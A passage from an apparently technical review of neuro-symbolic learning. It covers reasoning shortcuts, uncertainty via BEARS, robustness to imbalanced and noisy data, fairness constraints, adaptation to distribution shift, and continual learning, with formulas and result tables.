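If no affordable remedy is available, a system can at least report which concepts it can't determine. BEARS does this by training several perception networks that all get the outputs right but disagree about the concepts. It trains them one after another, and the $t$-th network maximizes

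$$\log P_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j\Big) + \gamma_2\, H(p_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the network's distribution over concepts. The first term rewards correct outputs. The second rewards difference from the average of the networks so far, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the third rewards uncertainty. The designer chooses the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

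For the pair of a 1 and a 3, five networks might each learn a different row of the first table. Averaging them gives each reading a probability of 0.2, so the concepts are very uncertain, but the sum remains certain because all five readings add up to 4. If the training data also include a pair of 1s, all the networks have to learn the same reading, and the uncertainty disappears.

A single standard network can't represent this state because it gives each image its own probabilities and treats them as independent. If it gave both images a probability of 0.2 for each digit from 0 to 4, the probability that the sum is 4 would be only 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. Training would penalize this heavily, so the network becomes confident in one reading.

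Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS on MNIST-Half. The table shows calibration errors, so lower is better.

| Design | Concepts, familiar pairs | Concepts, familiar pairs, with BEARS | Concepts, new pairs | Concepts, new pairs, with BEARS | Sums, new pairs | Sums, new pairs, with BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
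| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

BEARS was confident about the 0, the only digit the data determine, and uncertain about the others. An ordinary ensemble, which has no term to make its members disagree about concepts, reduced DeepProbLog's error on familiar pairs only from 0.69 to 0.64. But an error of 0.37 remains with BEARS, so the system's confidence is still far from reliable, even if it helps to show which concepts are worse than others.

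Training time grows with the number of networks, and 5 to 10 were enough in these experiments. The uncertainty can also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because a person can label the objects on which the networks' predictions differ most. On a task with coloured shapes, 50 such labels raised accuracy on concepts above 90%. Accuracy was about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by the confidence of a single DeepProbLog network.

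### Measuring shortcuts and inspecting concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) built rsbench, a collection of tasks and tools for measuring shortcuts. It includes the driving task and several versions of digit addition. One of its tools, countrss, estimates the number of deterministic shortcuts before training. As Marconato and colleagues explain, it encodes the conditions on the map $\alpha$ as a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to count the solutions. A designer can use this estimate to check whether a planned data set leaves room for shortcuts, and whether another task or a few more combinations would help. The tool assumes that the network processes objects separately, since the formula would otherwise be far too large. It does not predict which of the possible shortcuts a network will learn.

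For trained networks, rsbench also measures concept collapse, the share of concepts that the network never uses. If the network uses only three digit labels for all ten digits, the collapse is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Andolfi and Giunchiglia measured a collapse of about 0.67 for DeepProbLog without mitigation and 0.00 with prototypes. But a low value doesn't show that the concepts are right, because a network that swaps the 1 and the 3 also has a collapse of zero.

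Defenders of neuro-symbolic systems can reply that none of this is a serious problem because people can inspect the concepts and find the fault, which is a good reply for gross errors. If a network classifies only 43% of digits correctly, the chance that it gets ten randomly chosen images all right is about one in 4,600. Anyone who compares a few images with their predicted digits will see the problem, just as plotting the dots exposed the shortcut in Pathfinder.

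Inspection is enough when people can recognize the concept in the input and agree on it, and when the sample includes the kinds of cases the system will be used on. Inspectors have to compare the concepts with the picture, because the trace alone doesn't show whether they match. Rarer errors require larger samples. An inspector has to check about 300 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects 1% of images. If people can't judge a concept, as with the texture of the photographed leaves, inspectors have nothing reliable to compare it with.

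Without concept labels, an engineer can train several systems that all get the outputs right and compare their concepts. If the concepts differ, at least one system has learned a shortcut, though systems with matching concepts may all have learned the same shortcut.

A shortcut can be hard to repair even after someone finds it. If a network has only swapped the 1 and the 3, someone can rename the two concepts and keep the network. If it classifies both as a 2, renaming can't recover the difference, and the network needs retraining. Repair may be unnecessary if the system only has to repeat its original task on the same kinds of input, since a shortcut leaves those answers correct. It becomes necessary when someone relies on the explanations, changes the rules, or uses the system on combinations missing from the training data.

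## Imbalanced data, noisy labels and unequal treatment of groups

A training set may lack some combinations of concepts, but it may also be too small, contain few examples of some outcomes or groups of people, or have wrong labels. A rule can make up for such a defect if it supplies what the network can't learn from the data, but it helps little if the network still has to learn the missing part from the same data.

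### Rare outcomes and small data sets

The neural baseline of Richards and colleagues reached only 28.3% accuracy at adding five digits, compared with 96% or more with rules. They attribute this partly to the rarity of extreme totals, which can't be the whole reason. Totals from 16 to 29 account for about 72% of the 100,000 possible combinations, so a network that had learned only these common totals would still score about 72%. The baseline must have failed on many common totals too, probably because it had to learn addition as well as the digits.

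Richards and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on a fraction of the data. The table shows accuracy on undisturbed inputs.

| Task | 5% of data, neural | 5%, with rules | 25%, neural | 25%, with rules | All data, neural | All data, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 3 digits | 17.8% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| 3s and 4s in 3 images | 93.0% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
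| CIFAR-10 | 41.1% | 30.1% | 58.8% | 51.6% | 77.2% | 71.3% |
| Spoken words | 44.6% | 42.1% | 75.6% | 74.8% | 86.2% | 87.7% |

For sums of three digits, the rule took the place of training examples. The baseline was still at 27.9% with a tenth of the data, but it nearly caught up with a quarter and drew level with all of it. (With 5% of the data, it also had the smaller relative loss under corruption, 39.8% against 44.8%. That works out to about 11% accuracy on corrupted images, against 51% with rules.)

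Richards and colleagues conclude that rules reduce the amount of training data needed only when a task has a known logical operation and a large class imbalance. The operation probably matters more than the imbalance. Counting 3s and 4s is also imbalanced, since all three images show a 3 or a 4 in only one case in 125, yet the baseline learned to count from very little data. A count has only four possible values, while a total has 28, so the rule supplies less information. Training both models on evenly distributed totals would show how much the imbalance contributes, but the study did not test this.

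On CIFAR-10, where the concepts are as hard to learn as the classes, the rules made the shortage of data worse. Five of the 11 concepts in the knowledge base each apply to a single class, such as feathers to birds and antlers to deer. This creates an imbalance even though the ten classes are equally common, because nine in ten pictures are negative examples of antlers. In the digit task, by contrast, every training example gives the same digit reader three images to learn from.

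### Missing records and wrong labels

Rules might also help when records are missing or labels are wrong. To test this, Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques Against Data Degradation*, proposed a score for how well a model withstands defects in its training data. Suppose the model has accuracy $A_0$ when trained on the original data and $A_i$ when trained on the $i$-th damaged version, and $m_i$ measures how far that version differs from the original. The score is

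$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\frac{A_i}{A_0}.$$

The robustness gain is the score of a model with rules divided by the score of the same network without them. A gain above 1 means that the rules helped the model keep its accuracy.

The score has the same weakness as relative accuracy loss. In an invented example, a data set has two damaged versions, with damage of sizes 1 and 3. A plain network's accuracy falls from 90% on the original data to 81% under the milder damage and 45% under the more severe damage, so its score is (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5)/2 = 1.2. The accuracy of a network with rules falls from 80% to 76% and 48%, which gives a score of about 1.38 and a gain of 1.15. The network with rules is still less accurate than the plain one on the original data and under the milder damage.

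Rafanelli and colleagues tested three ways of putting rules into a network. KINS adds modules that imitate the rules and trains them with the rest of the network, KILL penalizes broken rules during training, and KBANN builds the whole network from the rules. The data were 699 breast cancer examinations, 3,190 DNA sequences and 48,842 census records. The researchers removed up to 95% of the training records, added noise to the features, or changed up to 90% of the labels, and ran each experiment 30 times.

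| Data and defect | KINS | KILL | KBANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, missing records | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| DNA, missing records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Census income, missing records | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer, wrong labels | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| DNA, wrong labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Census income, wrong labels | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

With noisy features, every gain was between 0.995 and 1.015. Of all 27 gains, 24 were within 5% of 1, so the rules usually made little difference. Rafanelli and colleagues conclude that a training penalty is more robust to wrong labels than the other designs, but their significance tests do not support this. The tests compare each design's average accuracy with that of the plain network, and KILL, the design with the training penalty, did not differ significantly from the plain network on any of the three data sets with wrong labels.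 Five of the 27 comparisons were significant, and four of those involved KBANN.

KBANN's results on DNA are the exception. The task has three classes, so when 90% of the labels are wrong, the correct label appears on 10% of the examples in a class and each wrong one on about 45%. A network trained on these labels learns to favor the wrong classes, and the other models fell to about 20% accuracy. KBANN stayed at nearly 70% because it largely retained the biologists' rules from which it was built. That is only moderately better than the 52% it would get by always choosing the most common class.

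The same reliance on the rules lowered KBANN's score when records were missing. The rules describe only one of the three classes well, and with less than half the data, KBANN had too few examples to learn the other two. Rigid rules therefore protect a system from bad labels to the extent that the rules are better than the labels.

The most extreme settings have little practical relevance. With two classes, accuracy collapsed once about 54% of the labels were wrong, when wrong labels outnumbered correct ones. Such a data set is useless for ordinary training, but the score gives more weight to versions with more damage.

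### Irrelevant features tied to a class

A classifier trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong rule if an irrelevant feature happens to accompany a class in the training data. In 2021, Stammer and colleagues created a set of artificial scenes called CLEVR-Hans to study this problem. One of its classes consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images but can have any colour in the test images. A classifier that has learned to look for a grey cube does well on the training images but can misclassify test images in which the cube is another colour.

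One neuro-symbolic system first describes each object by its size, shape, colour and material, then uses these descriptions to classify the scene. If someone finds that a cube's colour affects the decision, they can mark colour as irrelevant for that class, and further training penalizes the system for relying on it. The same correction is hard to make in a network that works on pixels, because a grey cube's colour and shape occupy the same part of the image.

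*Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (2021) also uses rules about concepts to revise a model. The concepts come from probes, small classifiers that detect them in a network. One rule is that a striped, horse-like animal that is not black and white is not a zebra.

This kind of correction needs someone who knows that the feature is irrelevant, and it works only if the system has learned the concepts correctly. In the traffic-sign data described earlier, every diamond-shaped sign was white, so the network for "white" may have learned to respond to the shape. If it did, telling the system to ignore shape would not help, because shape would still affect the decision through the concept "white".

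### Differences between speaker groups

A model usually works less well for groups of people who appear rarely in its training data. The table shows the accuracy gap between well-represented and poorly represented speakers in the spoken-word task of Richards and colleagues.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neural baseline | 86.2% | 6.5 points |
| With rules, $k=3$ | 84.8% | 11.2 points |
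| With rules, $k=10$ | 85.5% | 7.5 points |
| With rules, $k=15$ | 87.7% | 6.6 points |
| With rules, $k=20$ | 87.3% | 2.6 points |

Richards and colleagues note that the gap narrowed steadily as $k$ rose, without the loss of overall accuracy that often accompanies such improvements. If the models recognize the well-represented speakers better, the figures also imply that the system with $k=20$ was more accurate for the minority than the baseline was, so the gap did not shrink only because accuracy fell for the majority.

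But the result depends on the model with $k=20$ alone, and there are no figures for variation between training runs. The baseline's own gap was 7.0 points with a tenth of the data, 2.4 with a quarter and 6.5 with all of it, a swing about as large as the improvement at $k=20$. In the runs with less data, the model with rules ($k=15$) had a gap one or two points smaller than the baseline's each time, but it was also slightly less accurate.

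It is also unclear why considering more proofs during training would help minority speakers. Their pronunciation may match a word's expected phonemes less closely, which would make less probable readings more important for them. A pronunciation table could equally put them at a disadvantage. If it lists only one standard form of "three", the system can recognize the word from a speaker who begins it with an "f" only if the network outputs a "th" that the speaker did not say.

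### Writing fairness as a rule

Instead of hoping that rules for the task will reduce differences between groups, a designer can add a rule about the groups themselves. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, did this with a Logic Tensor Network. They divided the women and men in a simulated credit data set into five levels of customer quality, and added one constraint for each level. Let $D(x)$ be the network's estimate that person $x$ will default on a loan, and let $F_1$ and $M_1$ be the women and men at the first level. The constraint is

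$$\forall x \in F_1,\; y \in M_1:\quad D(x) \leftrightarrow D(y).$$

The constraint means that a woman at this level defaults if and only if a man at the same level does. Training raises both the constraint's degree of truth and the network's accuracy on the labels. After training, the network doesn't need a customer's sex.

The degree of truth depends on the choice of fuzzy logic. The operators that Wagner and d'Avila Garcez describe give an implication from $a$ to $b$ the value $1-a+ab$, and "and" is a product. If "if and only if" means an implication in each direction, its value is

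$$(1-a+ab)(1-b+ab).$$

For a woman with an estimate of 0.3 and a man with 0.1, the formula gives 0.73 × 0.93, or about 0.68. If both have 0.3, the result falls to 0.79², or about 0.62, even though they are now treated equally. It reaches 1 only if both estimates are 0 or both are 1. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the constraint rewards pairs of estimates that are both close to 0 or both close to 1, as well as equal treatment.

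In the simulation, men and women were equally creditworthy, but errors in the recorded features made women look less so. The constraints cut the disparity from 0.64 to less than 0.001. This figure must be a difference between the groups, probably the one Wagner and d'Avila Garcez calculated from each feature's contribution to the prediction. They call it disparate impact, but they define that as the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive outcomes, with 1 as the ideal, so a fall to 0.001 would mean that the groups were treated less equally.

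The simulation also included each customer's true quality, which no lender knows. For real data on income, credit and reoffending, they used the trained network's scores instead. They ranked men and women separately (racial groups for the reoffending data), divided each group into fifths by score, and required one group's top fifth to get the same predictions as the other's. This assumes that the network ranks people correctly within each group and that any difference between the groups is bias.

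The resulting models met two fairness thresholds taken from earlier work and were on average 7.1% more accurate than another neural method with fairness constraints. But the other method used different networks, so the comparison doesn't show that writing the constraint in logic improved accuracy.

Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, made a more direct comparison. They trained a network to predict whether people on low incomes in the United States have public health insurance, then trained it further, penalizing it when changing a person's recorded race changed the prediction. One version expressed the penalty in fuzzy logic, and the other used cross-entropy, an ordinary training loss.

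| Training | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 79.1% | 13.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Penalty in fuzzy logic | 79.2% | 8.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Ordinary penalty | 79.4% | 9.1 points | 4.7 points |

Both penalties reduced the gaps without a loss of accuracy. There was no notable difference between them, so the benefit came from having a fairness penalty, however it was written. Kestel and Kern see the advantage of logic in letting someone try another definition of fairness by changing a formula instead of designing a new loss function.

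Kestel and Kern also warn that a Logic Tensor Network can't guarantee fairness, because it is only trained to make the constraint as true as possible. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) takes the opposite view, that such networks satisfy logical constraints "by design" and give stronger guarantees than methods that add a penalty to the loss. Kestel and Kern are right, since Wagner and d'Avila Garcez themselves describe their constraints as soft. Kestel and Kern suggest Logical Neural Networks, which build the formulas into the network's structure, for cases where a constraint must hold for every individual. They found no study that had used these networks for fairness.

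### Proxies and the causes of a difference

Changing a person's recorded race tests only whether the model uses that entry. It leaves the person's address and income unchanged, even if discrimination influenced both. This may be one reason a gap of about nine points remained in the insurance experiment.

Deleting the entry has the same weakness. Rafanelli and colleagues removed race from their census data to avoid social bias but kept each person's country of birth.

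*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposes a stricter test, under which a prediction is fair if it would be the same had the person belonged to another group and everything that follows from membership had changed too. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) describes a method that passes this test by using only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or through other variables. If ethnicity affects where people live, and where they live affects what they earn, a lender following this method can use neither address nor income.

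The test requires a causal diagram, which is itself a set of rules that somebody has to write. The model may use income unless the diagram has an arrow from ethnicity to income. A fairness check on the finished model won't reveal a missing arrow, because the check relies on the same diagram.

### Definitions that conflict

The designer also has to decide what fairness means. Kestel and Kern write several definitions as formulas that a Logic Tensor Network could use. Independence means the groups have the same rate of positive predictions. Separation means they have the same error rates. Sufficiency means a given prediction is equally informative for every group.

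These definitions can conflict even in a simple case. In this invented example, 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 30 of 100 in group B would.

| Lending policy | Approved, A and B | Share of repayers approved, A and B | Share of approved who repay, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 60 and 30 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Equal approval rates | 45 and 45 | 75% and 100% | 100% and 67% |
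| Equal error rates | 56 and 38 | 80% and 80% | 86% and 63% |

Perfect foresight satisfies separation and sufficiency but not independence. Equal approvals satisfy independence, but the lender then refuses 15 people in group A who would have repaid and accepts 15 in group B who will not. In the last row, the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. Approved applicants in group B are then less likely to repay than those in group A. As Kestel and Kern explain, separation and sufficiency are compatible only if predictions are perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate.

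Logic makes each definition precise but doesn't determine which one to use. In a Logic Tensor Network, the conflict may even go unnoticed, because if a designer adds all three formulas, training will make each of them partly true without indicating that they contradict each other.

Rules can also carry the prejudices of the people who write them. To show how easily a user can add a constraint, Kestel and Kern give the example that everyone in a certain demographic group must receive a positive outcome:

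$$\forall x:\; a(x)=2 \Rightarrow P(x)=1.$$

If the final 1 were a 0, the system would refuse everyone in the group, and it would learn that rule equally well. A reader can at least see what the formula does, but could not see the same prejudice in a network's weights.

Rules can also be prejudiced without anyone having written the prejudice into them. Sabbatini and Calegari (2026) note that existing methods for extracting rules from a trained model cannot enforce fairness during extraction. Rules that faithfully reproduce a biased model will therefore be biased too.

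### Modelling how the data became biased

A designer who can't settle on a definition of fairness may still know something about how the data went wrong. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, write that knowledge as a DeepProbLog program. Suppose loan officers reject 30% of the creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods. The network estimates the probability $q$ that an applicant can repay, and the program turns it into the probability of the decision in the records:

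$$P(\text{approved}) = \begin{cases} 0.7\,q & \text{in a poor neighbourhood,}\\ q & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

Training compares this probability with the recorded decision, just as it compares a predicted sum with the label in the digit task. If $q$ is 0.8, the program assigns a rejection a probability of 0.44 in a poor neighbourhood and 0.2 elsewhere. Because a rejection in a poor neighbourhood is less surprising, it lowers $q$ only about a third as strongly as one elsewhere. An approval raises $q$ equally strongly in both places. After training, the lender discards the program and uses $q$ directly.

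On artificial data with known bias, this method was nearly as accurate as a network trained on unbiased labels. Its main advantage appeared when the groups really did differ, because it removed only the part of the difference due to bias, while the competing fairness methods forced the whole difference to zero.

Adriaensen and colleagues also used records of 856 students. Other researchers had primed annotators against male students and asked them to predict who would pass an exam, so the data contain both biased guesses and actual results. When trained on the guesses, the method predicted the actual results better than the competing fairness methods did, but the gap between it and a network trained on the actual results was larger than it had been on artificial data. When Adriaensen and colleagues tested the same models against the biased guesses, the competing methods appeared better, so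 anyone with only biased labels to test on would have chosen the wrong method.

In a third experiment, they trained a network on inconsistent labels for whether a celebrity's mouth was slightly open. A program that allowed for errors linked to smiling, blur and high cheekbones did much better than a program that allowed for only one of these, but it achieved only part of the gain from using cleaned labels.

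All of this depends on knowing how strong the bias is. If 56% of applicants from a poor neighbourhood get loans, perhaps 80% can repay and the officers wrongly reject 30% of those, or perhaps only 56% can repay and there is no bias. Both explanations fit the records, so the system can't learn both the strength of the bias and the applicants' ability to repay from the records alone. Adriaensen and colleagues leave out the case where both are unknown and assume that the user knows the strength of the bias or can estimate it from a small sample with correct labels.

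The estimate doesn't have to be exact, since small errors in the assumed value made little difference to accuracy or fairness when the true bias was 0.3. To estimate the rate of wrongful rejections to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a user needs about 184 people from the disadvantaged group who are known to deserve a positive label. For loans, however, a lender can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by lending them the money.

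## Adapting to a changed environment

Even a system trained on sound data may later have to work in conditions the data did not cover. The table lists four kinds of change and what each would require of the digit adder.

| What changes | In the digit task | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Multiply the digits instead of adding them | A new program, provided the network recognizes the digits |
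| The appearance of inputs | Digits in chalk instead of ink | A network that can read chalk |
| The frequency of classes | Far more 7s than in training | New weights for the digit probabilities |
| The set of concepts | The letter A, standing for 10 | A new output, examples of the letter and a rule that uses it |

### A new rule for the same concepts

A programmer can turn a digit adder into a multiplier by replacing N1 + N2 with N1 × N2 in its program. A neural baseline that maps images straight to sums has no such line to replace, so it needs new examples labelled with products. *VAEL* (2022) demonstrated this early with a system that generates images. After training on addition, the system could draw pairs of digits with a given product, difference or power as soon as its designers replaced the program.

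The replacement fails if the network has learned the wrong digits, as happened when Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog only on the sums of three pairs.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, tested the idea on agents in small simulated worlds. Their agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and can then practise inside it. The neural baseline, DreamerV3, also learns to predict rewards from the world model's internal state, which ties it to the goal it trained on. The neuro-symbolic version first predicts a few symbols $s$, such as the agent's coordinates, from the internal state $h$. A rule then computes the reward $r$ from them:

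$$P(r \mid h) = \sum_{s} P_{\text{rule}}(r \mid s)\, p(s \mid h).$$

If the goal is in column 4 and row 2, and the network gives those coordinates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the predicted chance of a reward is 0.72. The designer moves the goal by changing the column and row numbers in the rule.

In four of the five worlds, the agent first learned to reach a goal in one room and then had to reach one in the opposite room. In the fifth, it had to push boxes to new positions. All the agents practised the new task only inside their world models. Each method had three training runs.

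| World model | Coordinate labels in training | What it learned anew | Worlds in which it adapted well |
|---|---|---|---|
| With rules | All | Behaviour | 5 of 5 |
| With rules | Some | Behaviour | 4 of 5 |
| With rules | None | Behaviour and reward prediction | 4 of 5 |
| DreamerV3 | None | Behaviour and reward prediction | 0 of 5 |
| DreamerV3 | None | Everything | 1 of 5 |

The first two models had coordinate labels that DreamerV3 lacked, so comparing the third and fourth rows is fairer. Both models in those rows learned to predict the new rewards from stored experience, but the one that used symbols did much better. However, DreamerV3 had failed to learn even the original task reliably in two of the worlds, so its failures there don't measure adaptation alone.

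The models with coordinate labels could also plan for the new goal without further training. With full labels, they succeeded in 75.6% of trials, compared with 79.3% for a planner that had a perfect simulator and the same search limit. Most of their failures therefore probably came from the limited search.

The method assumes that actions have the same effects as before and that the existing symbols can express the new goal. A designer who gave the model only coordinates could not ask the agent to face north. Tamassia and colleagues also warn that if the symbols don't match what they stand for, the new rule will reward the wrong situations.

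### New appearances and new frequencies

A rule of addition remains correct when the digits are written in chalk, but it doesn't help the neural network read the digits. In the tests described earlier from *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, even faint noise made trained systems less accurate.

Rules protect much better when the change affects only the reasoning. *Position* (2026) compares Sudoku solvers on puzzles that differ in difficulty from the training puzzles. Even with the largest computing budget tested, which included 4,096 samples and a vote among them, the neural solver AKOrN broke the rules at a rate of about 10.5%. NeurASP, which reads the digits with a network and passes them to a logic solver, never broke the rules. But this result is based on the digits as the network read them, so if the network misreads a printed 3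 as an 8, the solver may return a valid solution to a different puzzle.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats changes in the frequency of classes separately, under the name label shift, and gives medical screening and fraud detection as examples. If the images of each digit look the same as before and only their frequencies have changed, a standard formula corrects the network's probabilities:

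$$p_{\text{new}}(d \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(d \mid x)\, \frac{P_{\text{new}}(d)}{P_{\text{old}}(d)}.$$

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of each digit gives an image a 0.6 probability of being a 1 and a 0.4 probability of being a 7. If 7s are now four times as common as 1s, the weights become 0.6 and 1.6, so the corrected probability of a 7 is about 0.73.

This correction suits a digit adder better than a network that predicts sums directly. When 7s become more common, more of the pairs that add up to 9 consist of a 7 and a 2. The images with the sum 9 therefore no longer look the same as before, which violates the formula's assumption. The images of each digit still satisfy it. (This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result.)

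In practice, someone has to estimate the new frequencies. *Online Test-Time Adaptation in Tabular Data with Minimal High-Certainty Samples* describes a method that uses no rules and estimates these frequencies from the model's most confident predictions. A digit adder could do the same, but if it confidently read 1s as 7s, it would overestimate how common 7s are and become even more likely to misread 1s as 7s.

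*TabLog* (2024) adapts the rules themselves, using only unlabelled data from the new setting. It assumes their logical structure stays the same while the numbers in them change. For example, a hospital's rule might say that blood pressure above 140 and age above 60 mean high risk. If the hospital buys a device that reads five points higher, the rule keeps its form but needs a threshold of 145. The method matched or outperformed other adaptation methods for tabular data. It would not suit a change that made age irrelevant, because that would change the rule's structure.

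### Learning one task after another

A system may also have to learn new tasks without losing the old ones. Neural networks are bad at this because training on a new task changes the weights that the old one relied on, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) began studying this problem for neuro-symbolic systems in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*.

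Their first benchmark splits digit addition into nine tasks with two sums each, from 0 and 1 up to 16 and 17. Small digits disappear from the later tasks because they can't produce large sums. They compared DeepProbLog with a concept bottleneck model that had the same kind of digit network but a learned last layer. Only the concept bottleneck model received digit labels, for 10% of the data. When trained on all the tasks together, both models got about 96% of the sums right.

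The table shows average accuracy over all nine tasks, measured after the last one. Replay stores up to 1,000 old examples and mixes them into later training. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the old network's outputs for those examples. The last row is COOL, the method Marconato and colleagues proposed.

| Training method | Sums, learned last layer | Sums, with rules | Digits, learned last layer | Digits, with rules |
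|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.7% | 6.9% | 36.2% | 6.7% |
| Replay | 13.3% | 44.3% | 43.5% | 62.0% |
| DER | 18.6% | 68.3% | 53.1% | 81.3% |
| COOL | 38.0% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 84.5% |

A model that retained only the last of the nine tasks would score 11.1% on sums, so rules alone did nothing to prevent forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting, which discourage changes to the network instead of replaying examples, also left DeepProbLog at 6.8%. With replay, however, the rules helped a great deal. DeepProbLog can forget only how to recognize digits, while the baseline can also forget how to add them.

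When rules were used, COOL's lead over DER on sums was smaller than DER's variation between runs. COOL's advantage was clearer on tasks the system had not yet trained on. Before training on each new task, DeepProbLog with COOL was on average 83 percentage points more accurate than an untrained network, compared with 45 points with DER.

The second benchmark shows how false concepts learned in one task can carry over into the next. The first task contains only four sums: 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. A network may read the 4 as a 9, which looks similar. It can then fit the sums by reading the 6 as a 1, the 0 as a 5, the 8 as a 3 and the 2 as a 7. The sums become 5 + 1, 9 + 1, 7 + 3 and 9 + 3, which have the same totals as before. The second task contains only odd digits, so this network can fit both tasks while reading every even digit as an odd one. It then fails when it has to add an even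 digit to an odd one.

Replaying old examples with their sums can't correct this, because the false reading fits them too. COOL therefore stores the network's concept probabilities for old images, $\tilde q$, and penalizes later changes in them. This is concept rehearsal. For each stored image $x$ with answer $y$, the added loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z \mid x)\,\|\,\tilde q\big) - \beta \log P_\theta(y \mid x),$$

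where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and the second term is ordinary replay. Suppose the old network gave an image of a 4 a probability of 0.9 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 9. If later training reverses these, the first term rises from 0 to about 1.76 (with $\alpha=1$), even if every stored sum is still right.

Rehearsal preserves whatever concepts the network has learned, so COOL also needs some concept labels to help it learn the correct ones. The table shows DeepProbLog's results when 10% of the examples had such labels. The object benchmark has five tasks, each with two new shapes and two new colours, and the system must determine whether two objects share a shape, a colour, both or neither.

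| Benchmark and method | Answers on the training tasks | Concepts | Answers on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DER | 77.5% | 49.5% | 6.8% |
| Digits, COOL | 70.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% |
| Objects, DER | 75.1% | 19.2% | 26.1% |
| Objects, COOL | 85.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

DER's digit accuracy of 49.5% is close to what a network would score if it read every odd digit correctly and every even digit wrongly. DER still gave more correct answers than COOL on the training tasks, so anyone who compared the methods only on those answers would have chosen the worse one for new combinations.

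The 91.9% accuracy on objects is weaker evidence than the accuracy on concepts, because the two objects in every new combination differ in both shape and colour, so a system that always answered "neither" would score 100%. Accuracy on concepts was almost as high (85.9%) with about 12 labelled examples per task. Without labels, COOL's concepts were about as bad as DER's on both benchmarks.

Later work has moved to longer and more varied sequences. *LTLZinc* (2025) generates benchmarks for continual learning and for rules about the order of events. In its tests of temporal reasoning, results depended on the reasoner. On one task, a briefly trained Scallop module was competitive on short sequences but failed on long ones, while ProbLog did about equally well after short and long training.

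### Concepts the system has never met

A digit network with ten outputs can only classify the letter A as one of the digits. If it classifies the letter as a 4, the program adds 4 without raising an error. To fix this, the designer must add an output, train it on examples and state in the program that A means 10. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for robots. The procedure adds a new category only after more than one abnormal observation, so that the robot doesn't mistake a passing disturbance for a new kind of object.

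A network can also confuse new concepts with old ones. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a driving system that receives a new rule to stop at stop signs. After further training, its network may treat stop signs and red lights as the same concept because both require the car to stop, much like the earlier confusion of red lights with pedestrians.

New combinations of known concepts are easier to adapt to. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) tests systems that add several digits in one image. On classes absent from training, both its own system and an earlier neuro-symbolic one did better than the neural baselines. But the earlier system could not be applied when the number of digits changed, so an addition rule is not enough if the rest of the system accepts only a fixed number of inputs.

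### Broken rules as a signal

A deployed system rarely receives correct answers to compare with its outputs, so it needs another sign that its environment has changed. One possible sign is an output that breaks a known rule. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024) starts from the fact that an output that contradicts correct knowledge must contain an error. For example, two 7s in one row of a Sudoku show that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

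The ordinary digit adder never produces this signal, because any two digits have a valid sum. It needs a second source of information, such as a printed total. Abductive learning could then use contradictions between the digits and the total to retrain the network. As *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) explains, the reasoner replaces a contradictory reading with the most probable one that fits the known answer $y$:

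$$\bar z = \arg\max_{z\,:\,\text{the rules derive } y \text{ from } z}\; \prod_i p_i(z_i).$$

The network then trains on $\bar z$ as if it were correct. But many readings may fit, and training can reinforce a wrong choice.

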